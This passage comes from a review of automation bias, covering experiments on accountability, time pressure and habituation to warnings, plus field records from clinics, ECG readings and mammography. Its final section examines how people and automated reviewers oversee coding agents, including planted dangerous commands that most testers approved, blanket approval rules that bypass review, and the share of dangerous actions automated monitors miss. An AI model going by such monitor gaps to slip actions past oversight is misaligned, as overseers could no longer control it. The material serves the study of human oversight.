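Another way to test the role of limited attention is to keep the workload the same and change what people are accountable for. In *Accountability and automation bias*, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (2000) had 181 participants use a flight simulation with an automated aid like the one in Skitka's other experiments. Participants held accountable for accuracy made fewer omission and commission errors and checked the aid more often, while those held accountable for speed did not improve.

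The accurate group had no more time and no fewer tasks than the others, so its members must have had attention to spare or have taken it from something they now considered less important. Either way, part of the other groups' bias came from how they prioritised their attention rather than from a fixed limit on it. People who limit their checking to save effort should behave like this when errors start to have consequences for them.

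A throughput target makes caseworkers answerable for speed. Their manager can count decisions every evening but rarely learns of a wrong refusal. Even an office that tells staff to put accuracy first can therefore give them a strong reason to put speed first. The experiment did not test an accuracy rule and a quota together, which is the combination most offices use, so it can't show which would have the stronger effect. It does suggest that a quota works against training, because the quota rewards the opposite of what the course teaches.

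It is difficult to measure accuracy well enough to hold people to it. Suppose two caseworkers each review 100 recommendations a day, ten of which are wrong, and one accepts six of the wrong ones while the other accepts three. If a manager re-decides five of each caseworker's accepted recommendations a day, then after 20 working days the manager will have found about six errors by the first caseworker and three by the second. Chance could easily produce that difference. If the manager instead plants five known errors a day in each queue, the first caseworker will have accepted about 60 of 100 over the same period and the second about 30, a difference that chance is very unlikely to produce. Planted errors would add 5% to the queue, and the office would have to remove them before they reached an applicant.

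Accountability may do less for professionals. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues made some airline pilots accountable for their performance in a simulator, which had no significant effect. But pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more and made fewer errors, whichever group they were in. The researchers found this only afterwards, and conscientious pilots may be more likely both to feel accountable and to check. A plausible reason for the null result is that airline pilots already feel responsible for their aircraft, so an experimenter can't add much.

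In *Does Accountability and an Automation Decision Aid's Reliability Affect Human Performance*, 52 students tried to identify targets using an aid that was right either 60% or 80% of the time. Those with the worse aid made more errors, but this difference disappeared among students who were accountable for their performance. Accountability may be most useful when the system is poor. It may help less in an office whose system is right 90% or 98% of the time, because a caseworker there has to do many fruitless checks to find one mistake.

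### Remedies tested under time pressure

If the limited-attention explanation is right, remedies should lose their effect as people get busier. The two remedies that offices use most are warnings and training in the system's errors, but no published experiment appears to have varied either one together with workload.

Singh, Tiwari and Singh ran a flight simulation with 120 people, varying the automation's reliability and whether participants trained with it for 30 or 60 minutes. They measured how heavy the workload felt but did not vary it. The training was practice with the automation, not instruction in how it fails.

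The evidence on cognitive forcing is better. In *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023) asked people to choose medicines for sick aliens using a set of logical rules. Some participants saw the AI's recommendation and explanation from the start, some had to answer before seeing them, some got a random mixture of the two, and some had no AI. Participants under time pressure saw one timer for the whole session and another for each puzzle.

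In the main experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, either with or without time pressure throughout. Under time pressure, people who saw the advice from the start were faster than the other groups and over-relied on it more. Swaroop and colleagues found no such difference without time pressure. Answering before seeing the advice therefore seems to have helped more when people were in a hurry, whereas the limited-attention explanation predicts that remedies in general help less under time pressure.

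This makes sense because the remedy controls when the advice appears, and a hurried person who could ignore a warning can't copy an answer that isn't on the screen yet. Delaying the advice does slow people down, since those who saw it from the start were also the fastest. The puzzles also took far less time than reviewing a folder of payslips, so people could still think first under pressure.

The result also needs some caution because a significant difference under pressure and none without it do not prove that pressure changed the size of the difference. In research on answer-first designs cited by Swaroop and colleagues, Cao and colleagues found that time pressure could raise or lower reliance on the AI, depending on the task and on when in the decision the pressure began.

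An earlier experiment by Swaroop and colleagues, with 159 people, switched time pressure on and off in five-minute blocks. Participants changed their behaviour when they first came under pressure, then behaved much the same even after the timer was removed. If this also happens over months, an office that raises its quota to clear a backlog may not get careful checking back when it lowers the quota. The experiment only hints at this, because participants spent just twenty minutes on puzzles.

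In both experiments, people who over-relied on the AI in the first half tended to do so in the second. Those who over-relied less did better with the AI than either people alone or the AI alone. An office might therefore get most of the benefit by requiring only the caseworkers who accept the most planted errors to give their own answer before seeing the AI's, and letting the rest work at full speed.

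Tatasciore and Loft's experiment varied the time limit and also tested a possible remedy by varying how much the aid revealed about the basis for its advice. The experiment is therefore relevant to explanations, but not to courses or disclaimers.

One reason nobody has run the equivalent experiment on warnings may be the large sample it would need. Suppose a warning reduces acceptance of wrong recommendations from 50% to 40% when people have plenty of time. If the decisions were independent, an experiment would need about 780 decisions on wrong recommendations to have an 80% chance of detecting this effect. If the warning were only half as effective at 60 applications an hour, detecting that drop in effectiveness would take about 12,500 such decisions, or 1,250 people with ten planted errors each. Few laboratory experiments on automation bias have been close to that size, but a government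 agency with several thousand caseworkers could run one in a few weeks.

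## Studies of repeated exposure

Most of the experiments on training, warnings and displays lasted between a few minutes and a few hours. A caseworker who decides 100 applications a shift will see the same disclaimer about 22,000 times in a working year of 220 days. A remedy that works at first may have no effect months later.

### Why a remedy might wear off

Caseworkers may become habituated to a warning, which means they respond to it less and less as it keeps appearing without consequence. They may also come to trust the system more as its recommendations keep being right, or seeming to be. And they may forget their training. In all three cases, an office would see caseworkers slowly accept more wrong recommendations, but each cause would need a different response.

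| Cause | Grows with | What should restore checking |
|---|---|---|
| Habituation to a warning | Times the caseworker has seen it | A break from the warning, or a new appearance |
| Trust in a reliable system | Recommendations that seemed right | An error the caseworker notices |
| Forgetting of training | Time since the course, without practice | A refresher course |

Trattner (2026), in *Verification Learning Theory*, gives a simple formula for how trust might grow:

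Perceived reliability = (κρ₀ + m) / (κ + n)

Here ρ₀ is the reliability people have heard the system has, n is the number of its answers they have seen, and m is how many of those proved right. κ is the weight they give the stated figure, measured in observed answers. Suppose a caseworker hears in training that 90% of recommendations are right, and gives this the weight of 20 observed recommendations. If they learn of all ten errors in their first 100 recommendations, they still put the system's reliability at 90%. If they notice none of the errors, they put it at about 98% by the end of the first shift. Trattner has tried the model only in simulations, and it assumes that people learn whether each answer was right, which caseworkers rarely do.

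To separate the causes, an office would have to introduce the remedy at different times for different people. In *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, Wang and Baiocchi (2026) propose a trial in which some people always have an AI's help, some never do, and others start or stop using it on staggered dates. The same design would work for testing a warning.

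Suppose, with invented figures, that a new warning helps caseworkers catch two more errors per shift in its first month. In the sixth month, caseworkers who have seen it from the start catch only 0.5 more than colleagues who have never seen it, while those seeing it for the first time catch 1.5 more. The benefit for the first group has fallen by 1.5 errors per shift. Repeated exposure to the warning accounts for one of these, because the first-time group has used the system for just as long. Something else that changed over the six months, such as growing trust in the system, accounts for the other 0.5.

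To test for forgetting separately, the office could train two groups six months apart and start both on the system on the same day. If the group trained earlier did worse, forgetting would be the likely reason, because neither group would have had time to grow to trust the system or tire of its warnings.

Showing the warning on a random half of each caseworker's applications would be easier, but Wang and Baiocchi show that designs like this give biased results when past exposure changes later behaviour. A caseworker who sees a warning half the time gets used to it more slowly, and may stay cautious on the applications without it. They reviewed 274 randomised trials of AI assistance, and only 51 dealt with such changes at all.

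### Two hours with a reliable aid

Reichenbach and colleagues tracked trust and checking for up to two hours in the Berlin life-support simulator. Their 88 engineering students first spent about four hours learning to diagnose faults by hand, and had to pass a test on another day. They then worked with an aid that diagnosed each fault and carried out the repair once they confirmed it. The researchers warned all the students to cross-check every diagnosis.

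The first diagnosis was wrong for half of the students. Everyone then received either five correct diagnoses over half an hour or 20 over two hours, followed by a wrong one. The researchers told all the students to expect two and a half hours of work, so nobody could guess when the session would end. The table shows how many followed the final wrong diagnosis.

| Earlier experience | After 5 correct diagnoses | After 20 correct diagnoses | Total |
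|---|---|---|---|
| No failure | 6 of 22 | 3 of 22 | 9 of 44 (20.4%) |
| One failure at the start | 0 of 22 | 2 of 22 | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

One early failure seems to have protected people from the next, which fits the Berlin training experiments of 2008. But only 11 students made the error, so the size of the benefit is very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval from about 2 to 30 percentage points. An exact test, which suits such small numbers better than the paper's test, gives a borderline result (p ≈ 0.05).

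Students did no worse after twenty correct diagnoses than after five. If anything, those who had seen no failure did better after twenty, whereas growing complacency would have made them do worse. With so few errors, however, the results don't rule out a rise of 12 percentage points in the error rate after the longer run.

The record of which readings students opened is stronger evidence against rapid decay. Over the two hours, students who had experienced the early failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's correct diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others, and neither figure changed significantly from one half hour to the next. Trust among students who had experienced the early failure dropped sharply afterward and recovered over about 20 correct diagnoses, though it never reached the level of students who had seen no failure. In Trattner's model, people check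 less as the system seems more reliable, but these students' checking stayed high even as their trust largely returned.

These students had good reasons to keep checking. They had trained for hours, they could open the readings with one click, and a wrong repair left a red light on the screen. Twenty correct diagnoses is also a short run, since a caseworker with the ordinary quota of 100 a shift sees that many correct recommendations in under two hours.

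People may also keep opening the readings but take in less of what they see, which a log of opened readings would not show. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened everything they needed. Four had opened it all but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these four remembered the nitrogen flow as normal, as the aid's diagnosis implied, when it was far too low. The remaining student knew about the contradiction but followed the aid anyway and could not give a clear reason. Of the 77 students who caught the error, only four failed to recall everything they had checked.

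Manzey and colleagues published this experiment again in 2012, together with another in which 18 students followed a wrong diagnosis, 11 of them after opening every reading needed to check it. Across both experiments, 16 of the 29 people who made the error had opened all the necessary readings. In the other experiment, students who caught the error spent longer on each reading that contradicted the aid, while those who missed it spent no longer than usual. The students who missed it seem to have kept opening the readings after they stopped paying attention to them, a decline that a manager could not detect by counting what they opened.

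Opening fewer documents can also be an improvement. In the same experiment, students gradually stopped looking at readings that were useful but unnecessary for the diagnosis, and kept looking at about 90% of the essential ones. A caseworker who stops opening tenancy agreements when the system recommends refusal for high income may simply have learned that those agreements aren't needed to check that recommendation.

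### Fifty decisions in ten blocks

People with less training can become less careful much sooner. In *Is Overreliance on AI Provoked by Study Design?*, Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2023) had 47 people read 50 short biographies and choose each person's occupation from five options, with an AI's prediction displayed above the text. The AI was right 80% of the time, with one wrong prediction in each block of five tasks, so the researchers could track how over-reliance changed across the ten blocks.

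Among people who did all 50 tasks in one sitting, the fitted trend in over-reliance rose from about 47% in the first block to 60% in the last, while their time per biography fell from about 24 seconds to 10. Practice could explain the faster work, but it should also have helped people reject wrong predictions, and they accepted more of them.

They probably accepted more correct predictions too. Across all the groups, agreement with the AI rose by roughly nine percentage points, about as much as over-reliance did, and most of the predictions were correct. Growing reliance may therefore have made people more accurate overall, even as they caught fewer of the AI's mistakes. In the benefits office, where 90% of recommendations are correct, the same increase in reliance could improve a caseworker's overall accuracy while the office issued more wrong refusals.

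Some participants did the tasks in ten short sessions at least an hour apart. If tiredness caused the growing over-reliance, the breaks should have prevented it. Over-reliance still rose among those who saw the AI's predictions with explanations, which highlighted words in the biography. It fell slightly among those who saw no explanations. Zhang and colleagues advise caution about this exception because each of the four groups had only about 12 people. The short sessions also weren't very restful, since participants complained about how many there were.

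People may drift mainly when nothing reminds them to check, which would explain the contrast with the Berlin simulator. The Berlin students had a warning, thorough training and an alarm that exposed a wrong repair, while Zhang's participants had a short introduction to an easy task. Vicente and Matute's results are consistent with this explanation, since errors rose mainly among students who received no figure for the AI's accuracy. But none of these experiments ran long enough to show whether a warning only postpones the drift.

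### Security warnings in the brain and on the phone

Researchers have studied habituation most closely with computer security warnings, such as a browser's notice that a website may be unsafe. Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, found that activity in the brain's visual processing areas dropped sharply the second time people saw a warning and kept falling after that. It fell less with "polymorphic" warnings, which change their appearance.

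In *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018), Vance, Jenkins and colleagues extended this research to a five-day working week. Fifteen people lay in a brain scanner each day and rated the severity of 40 warnings, each of which appeared four times a day. Half of the warnings always looked the same. The others varied, appearing with a symbol, on a red background, jiggling or zooming in.

An eye tracker counted how many times people's gaze settled on each warning. The average fell from 9.1 on the first day to 7.4 on the fifth, a drop of about 19%. Within a day, the count fell by about 0.76 between the first and fourth showings. It rose by 0.37 overnight, recovering only about half of that loss, so it continued to decline from day to day. Attention to the changing warnings fell more slowly, but it didn't recover any better overnight.

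People who look at a warning less may still obey it, because they may recognise it instantly. Vance and colleagues therefore studied behaviour in a three-week field experiment with 102 students, who installed and ranked three phone apps every weekday. Before each installation, a notice listed what the app would be allowed to do. The researchers had told the students to refuse any app with one of four risky permissions, such as selling their web-browsing data, and had tested them on those permissions.

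| Notice | Risky apps refused at the start | Risky apps refused after three weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Always the same design | 87% | 55% |
| Changing design | 87% | 76% |

The students saw fewer than five notices a day, so the fall of 32 percentage points came after only about 70 notices. Changing the design prevented roughly two-thirds of the fall. Students were also more likely to refuse a risky app after at least a day without notices. Vance and colleagues report this recovery as significant, but a two-sided test gives p ≈ 0.06.

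Habituation may not explain the whole decline. Nothing bad happened to students who installed a risky app, so they may have learned that the danger was not real. They may also have accepted risky apps because refusing one meant finding another. Both explanations apply equally to the group whose notices kept changing, so they can't easily account for the 21-point gap between the groups, but they could account for much of that group's 11-point fall.

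### How far this applies to AI recommendations

The phone notices were more informative than a general disclaimer. About a third of them listed a risky permission, and students had to read each notice to find out whether it did. A caseworker who stops reading "this system can make mistakes" misses no new information, because the sentence never changes. The phone experiment is a better guide to confidence displays and specific warnings than to general disclaimers, because a caseworker who stops looking at those will miss the one that matters.

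Such displays also give false alarms by design, since most of the folders marked 70% contain no error. Each check that finds nothing takes four minutes, whereas a student could refuse an app with a tap. Caseworkers may therefore start to ignore low confidence figures even if they still notice them, and a new colour scheme would not prevent that.

Office workers would also see warnings much more often. A caseworker with 100 applications a shift would see 70 warnings before the end of the first day. If habituation depended only on the number of warnings, a decline that took the students three weeks would take the caseworker less than a shift. The spacing of the warnings probably matters too, because the students partly recovered overnight, but the phone experiment cannot show how much. The changing notices had 16 designs, so each student saw each design only four or five times on average. The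 caseworker would see each one six times a day, and would probably soon habituate to the ones that jiggle.

Vance, Kirwan and colleagues (2017), in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*, concluded from five days of data that single-session experiments are a valid substitute for longer ones. That is reassuring about the general pattern of habituation, but caseworkers use the system for much longer than a week.

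*The Transparency Trap* (2026) argues from earlier research that people learn to treat an AI disclaimer as background text when it appears on every output regardless of risk. It also suggests that people may take a disclaimer as a sign of honesty and trust the system more. Both effects are plausible. Showing the warning only on doubtful recommendations would reduce the first, since the caseworker would see it less often and have more reason to read it.

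### Follow-ups after days and months

The longest follow-up of a lesson on handling AI advice appears to be two days, in Clerc and colleagues' workshop for French schoolchildren. The experiments on AI warnings measured the warnings' effects within the same session or conversation. No published study seems to have trained or warned professional reviewers and then tested them on planted errors weeks later, though the literature is scattered and one could exist. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* (2026), a paper on teaching people to resist AI's errors, lists a delayed test of actual behaviour among the requirements for a proper trial of such teaching.

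Research on misinformation has longer follow-ups, with mostly discouraging results. *From Diagnosis to Inoculation* cites a finding that "inoculation", which exposes people to a weak dose of manipulation to prepare them for it, weakens after about 13 days without a reminder. *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning* (2026) reports a one-week follow-up of fact-checking help in three countries. Compared with people who had no help, those given links or a fixed text showed no change over the week in how well they told true claims from false ones. Those who had used a chatbot got slightly worse, though across all three countries this could be due to chance (p = 0.09).

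A four-week study, *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025), found that conversations with an AI helped people judge news at the time, but that their unaided accuracy fell over the month. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show that the AI caused the fall. Both this study and the chatbot study tested help from an AI, whereas training for caseworkers is meant to help them resist an AI.

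According to Trattner, the effects of most training in judging claims faded within weeks or months where researchers measured them. In the most encouraging result, people who learned rules for assessing claims about medical treatments, in school lessons or from a podcast, still benefited a year later. A caseworker might likewise remember for a year that a payslip takes precedence over the system's recommendation.

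However, remembering the rule may not be enough. Skitka's students all recalled that the instruments were always accurate, but still followed most of the wrong directives about an hour after being told this. Caseworkers tested a year after a course could therefore remember all of it and still miss errors planted in their queues because they had stopped checking.

The causes may also reinforce each other. Trattner's model draws on memory research in which each use of a piece of knowledge strengthens it, and uses spread over time make it last. If that holds for checking, a caseworker who opens folders every day regularly practises the income rules. One who has come to trust the system gets no practice, and may struggle to remember the rules when a doubtful case prompts a look at the payslip.

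## Records from working systems

Unlike most experiments on automation bias, records from real workplaces cover thousands of decisions, made by staff who have used a system for months or years, about people whom a mistake can hurt. But the records rarely include the right answer to each case, and nobody assigns staff at random to busy and quiet days. If the busiest caseworkers in a benefits office reject the fewest recommendations, their quota may have made them careless, or the office may be giving its easiest cases to its fastest staff.

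A high acceptance rate is weak evidence of automation bias on its own. If the benefits office's system made 1,000 recommendations and 20 were wrong, a reviewer who judged every case correctly would still accept 98% of them.

| Caseworker | Wrong advice accepted (of 20) | Right advice rejected (of 980) | Acceptance rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes no mistakes | 0 | 0 | 98% |
| Catches half the errors | 10 | 0 | 99% |
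| Rejects ten at random | 19.8 | 9.8 | 99% |
| Accepts everything | 20 | 0 | 100% |

If a system is right 98% of the time, a caseworker who makes no mistakes has an acceptance rate only two percentage points lower than one who never opens a folder. The rate is more informative if the office knows how accurate the system is. If only 900 of 1,000 recommendations were right and a caseworker accepted 980, the caseworker accepted at least 80 of the 100 wrong ones.

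When records lack the correct answers, experts can supply them by re-examining old cases, or the office can plant errors. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends testing the people who approve AI agents' actions by sending them harmless but materially wrong proposals, which the system blocks before they take effect. It also recommends recording how long each approval takes and how often people edit or reject a proposal.

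### Alerts in New York clinics

Medical record systems log every alert and what the clinician did about it. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) analysed three and a half years of these logs from 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at primary care clinics in and around New York City. The clinicians received about 1.27 million reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies.

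The reminders are more informative than the drug warnings because the clinicians accepted fewer than 1% of the warnings, which left that rate little room to fall. The table compares clinicians above and below the median on each measure.

| Measure | Reminders accepted, below median | Reminders accepted, above median |
|---|---|---|
| Visits per year | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Patients per year | 21.7% | 20.7% |
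| Patients' number of illnesses | 23.5% | 18.9% |
| Reminders per visit | 26.7% | 15.8% |
| Share of reminders that were repeats | 25.4% | 17.0% |

After adjustment for other differences, each additional reminder per visit was associated with a 30% lower acceptance rate, which supports the overload explanation. The drop also implies that clinicians acted on roughly the same number of reminders however many they received. For example, a clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit, while one who gets four and accepts 14% acts on 0.56. Clinicians would show this pattern if they had time for only a fixed amount of extra work per visit.

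The result for repeats is better evidence of habituation to uninformative alerts. A repeat was a reminder that the same clinician had already received about the same patient that year. The acceptance rate was 10% lower for each increase of five percentage points in the share of repeats. Ancker and colleagues count this as overload too, because clinicians have to sort the repeats from the useful reminders. But clinicians may also have learned that repeats rarely tell them anything new. They dismissed 87.9% of repeats when they had dismissed the first reminder, compared with 51.9% when they had accepted it. Some of those dismissals were probably sensible, since a patient who refused a vaccine once may refuse it again.

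The number of visits per year made no significant difference, but this may not count against the limited-attention explanation, because a yearly total depends heavily on how many days someone works. The median clinician had 1,357 visits a year, or about six per day over 220 working days, so many clinicians probably worked part-time at these clinics. Someone who works twice as many days sees twice as many patients without having less time for each. The researchers had no data on time pressure or interruptions, so the study can't show what happens when a clinic shortens its appointments.

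Hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* named time pressure as a source of fatigue, along with information overload and irrelevant alerts. They also reported quickly dismissing alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart for another reason, which is when most of the reminders in New York appeared.

Ignoring a useful alert (under-reliance) and approving a wrong refusal (over-reliance) may each be the easiest way to clear the screen. A heavier workload could therefore lower acceptance of automated advice in a clinic and raise it in a benefits office, even if it affected attention the same way in both.

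### Misread electrocardiograms

Most modern electrocardiogram machines print a suggested diagnosis beside the trace of the heart's electrical activity. In *Erroneous computer-based interpretations of atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter*, Lindow, Kron and colleagues (2019) checked how often doctors at 31 Swedish primary care centres corrected these suggestions. Atrial fibrillation and atrial flutter are abnormal heart rhythms that doctors often treat with anticoagulants, which prevent clots but can cause bleeding.

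Over six months, the machines suggested one of these diagnoses for 988 patients. Specialists re-read the traces and found that 89 of the suggestions were wrong. The original doctor's reading was on record for 77 of these cases, and the doctor had accepted the wrong diagnosis in 36 (47%). Twelve patients began taking anticoagulants they did not need, though the researchers found no major bleeding among them.

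A log of acceptances alone would have shown little of this. If the doctors accepted every correct diagnosis and 47% of the wrong ones, they accepted about 95% of all diagnoses, while a perfect reader would have accepted 91%.

Some doctors would have misread the same traces without a suggestion, so the 47% does not measure automation bias alone. In a randomised trial by Tsai and colleagues, described by Lindow and colleagues, hospital doctors in training read traces that the computer had misdiagnosed. They misread 52% when they saw its diagnosis and 43% when they did not, so the wrong suggestion accounted for about nine of the 52 percentage points. If the Swedish doctors were similar, the difficulty of the traces caused more of their mistakes than the computer's suggestions did.

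In the same trial, correct suggestions raised accuracy from 53% to 68%. With a machine that is right 91% of the time, these figures imply that, per 100 traces, correct suggestions would add about 14 correct readings and wrong ones would remove about one. Switching the suggestions off would prevent some automation bias but lead to many more mistakes.

Knowledge of the subject seems to have protected patients better than general caution would have. In nine of the Swedish cases, the doctor asked a cardiologist, who corrected the diagnosis every time. Hospital doctors in two earlier studies left 24% and 15% of wrong diagnoses uncorrected, lower rates than among the Swedish primary care doctors. Expertise may not explain the whole difference, because those studies used different machines and the primary care doctors may have asked for help with the traces that looked most doubtful.

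### Prompts in breast screening

Computer-aided detection marks areas of a mammogram that might show cancer. Taylor and colleagues ran a controlled test of it with 50 experienced readers from Britain's screening programme. Each reader examined old films from 180 women twice, once with the marks and once without. The readers' decisions affected no patients, and the researchers knew which 60 women had cancer. On average, the marks made no significant difference to how many cancers the readers caught or how many healthy women they would have recalled for further tests.

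*CAD in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2008) showed that the prompts did influence readers, but that their effects largely cancelled out in that average. The readers had drawn the position of every suspicious area on paper, so the researchers could compare the same area with and without a prompt. A correct prompt made readers more likely to notice a cancer. If the computer did not prompt a cancer, a reader was less likely to notice it than when the same reader had no computer help. False prompts made readers more likely to classify harmless areas as cancer.

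The drawings also showed that readers had made some correct decisions for the wrong reason. In about 13.5% of the decisions to recall a woman with cancer, the reader had marked only harmless areas as the most suspicious. These decisions would appear as successes in a log of recalls. Similarly, a caseworker could misread a payslip and refuse an application that should have been refused because of a forged tenancy agreement.

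Povyakalo, Alberdi and colleagues (2013), in *How to discriminate between computer-aided and computer-hindered decisions*, used the same data to examine which readers the prompts helped and which they hindered. Among the 44 readers who were less able to tell cancers from healthy cases, prompts raised detection of the 45 easier cancers by 1.6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.3 to 2.8), or about 32 more detections in 1,980 decisions. Among the six best readers, prompts lowered detection of the 15 harder cancers by 14.5 percentage points (3.4 to 25.7), or about 13 fewer detections in 90 decisions.

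This conflicts with the mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, in which the most experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions best. The type of error may explain the difference. Dratsch's radiologists saw a wrong rating that they could dispute. In Taylor's test, the computer failed to mark most of the hard cancers correctly, and an unmarked area gives a reader no suggestion to dispute. The best readers also had more room to get worse, because they were the ones who found those cancers unaided. The finding is tentative, since Povyakalo and colleagues chose how to group the readers and cases after looking at the data. Readers chosen for an unusually good unaided performance also tend to do worse the next time, though the researchers thought this had little effect.

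Checking can keep false prompts from causing unnecessary recalls. In *Human-AI Interaction in the ScreenTrustCAD Trial*, Dembrower, Crippa and colleagues (2025) examined women in a live screening trial whom doctors had recalled after discussing their mammograms. Cancer was more common among the women flagged by AI than among those flagged by a radiologist. The doctors may have been stricter with the AI's flags, or those flags may have been better. Either way, the result does not suggest that the doctors accepted the AI's flags uncritically.

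### Permission prompts from coding agents

Coding agents are AI systems that write software and run commands on a developer's computer. Many ask permission before running a command that could do damage, so a developer can face hundreds of approval decisions in a day. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of these requests but reject 39% of the agent's plans, so they don't accept everything it proposes.

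Most of the commands are probably safe, however, and a careful reviewer would approve nearly all of them. Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026) report in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* that OpenAI's automated reviewer for its coding agent, Codex, approves about 99% of the requests it reviews. By that standard, Claude Code's users are not especially lenient, although the two products may require approval for different actions.

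Anthropic got stronger evidence by planting errors. It hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic's automated reviewer blocked 89% of the same commands.

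The testers had less reason to be careful than most developers, because a bad command in the test environment could not damage their own projects. Anthropic also had a commercial interest in the result. It does not report how many harmless commands the testers and the automated reviewer refused, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would have caught 100% of the bad ones. Still, the gap between 13.6% and 89% is so large that these weaknesses probably don't explain all of it.

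People also change how they supervise an agent as they gain experience. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 did so in over 40%. But experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each step to watching and intervening when necessary.

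That is plausible, but interruptions are a poor measure of checking. People most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction (32%), and another 17% of interruptions happened because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. The figures also don't measure how many harmful actions went through while nobody was watching.

Some users avoid approval requests by writing rules that approve whole classes of command in advance. Trębacz and colleagues found a sizable minority inside OpenAI who allowed any command beginning with "python", which can run almost any program. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), human review contributed to 105 of 290 reports about coding agents. In 80 of these, users had let the agent act without asking, and in 31, the request did not give them enough information to judge it. For example, one request showed a routine-looking command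 to run a script but not the script's code. Reading such a request more carefully would not help unless the user also opened the script.

The companies responded mainly by moving most approvals from people to automated reviewers. Anthropic made automated review the default for new sessions on several of its plans in August 2026. The coding company Cursor has done the same for new users because, as Gomes and McPeak write in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, people stop reading carefully after enough repeated prompts. In an illustrative sample from OpenAI, 720 of 10,000 actions would have interrupted the user under manual approval. The automated reviewer approved 713 and refused seven. The agent found a safer alternative for four of those, leaving three for the user to consider.

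This should make the remaining requests easier to take seriously. Under manual approval, only about one request in 100 was for an action the automated reviewer would refuse, while all three remaining requests were. But nobody sees the dangerous actions that the automated reviewer wrongly approves, which were 11% of all dangerous actions in Anthropic's test. Both companies warn that their reviewers can fail, and Anthropic still recommends manual review of high-stakes changes to systems in use.

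The benefits office could use a second automated check in a similar way, though Article 14 would still require the office to keep a human in charge. This check would be harder to build, because a wrong refusal may look normal until someone compares it with the payslip, whereas a reviewer can often recognise a dangerous command from the command and its context.

### Where field and laboratory results differ

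The evidence on the effect of repetition is less consistent outside the laboratory. Anthropic's testers became less likely to catch a dangerous command as requests accumulated, much as the students in the three-week phone experiment refused fewer risky apps. Ancker and colleagues describe a study by Embi and Leonard in which doctors' response rate to alerts about clinical trials fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks. But in the New York clinics, responses to only one of six new reminders peaked early and then fell. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season.

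One possible explanation is that the clinicians were already used to reminders. They typically received more than 4,000 a year, so a new one may have looked like all the others from its first day. The researchers also compared monthly averages, which could hide a drop within the first week. These reminders had no clear early effect to lose, so the clinic data don't show that a warning keeps its effect.

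Telling people about an AI's errors reduced over-reliance in some experiments, but developers who know about the risks of coding agents seem to check less. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Of those aware of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who reported no such awareness. The gap remained after adjustment for how often and how long the developers had used agents.

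Awareness probably did not make them careless. Developers who give agents more freedom may run into more problems and so hear about more of them, and the adjustment might not fully capture this. Still, the survey is some evidence against the idea that awareness alone produces careful checking. As with the Berlin students, carefulness in one task did not reliably carry over to another. Of the developers who thoroughly reviewed the agent's code, 61% often approved its actions without close review, compared with 67% of the others.

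Developers who inspected the line-by-line changes to the code were less likely to approve several kinds of risky action. Wu and colleagues suggest that inspecting the changes gives developers something concrete to check, much as the highlighted path did in the maze experiments.

People seem to save some of their attention for riskier requests. *Let the Agent Do It?* (Salerno, Gao and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of software practitioners in which 76.6% said they looked more closely at requests to write or delete files or to gain extra privileges, although 33.6% said they had become less careful over time. In the same survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully. The last figure may be optimistic, given how few of Anthropic's testers refused a dangerous command, though the testers were different people in a less realistic setting.
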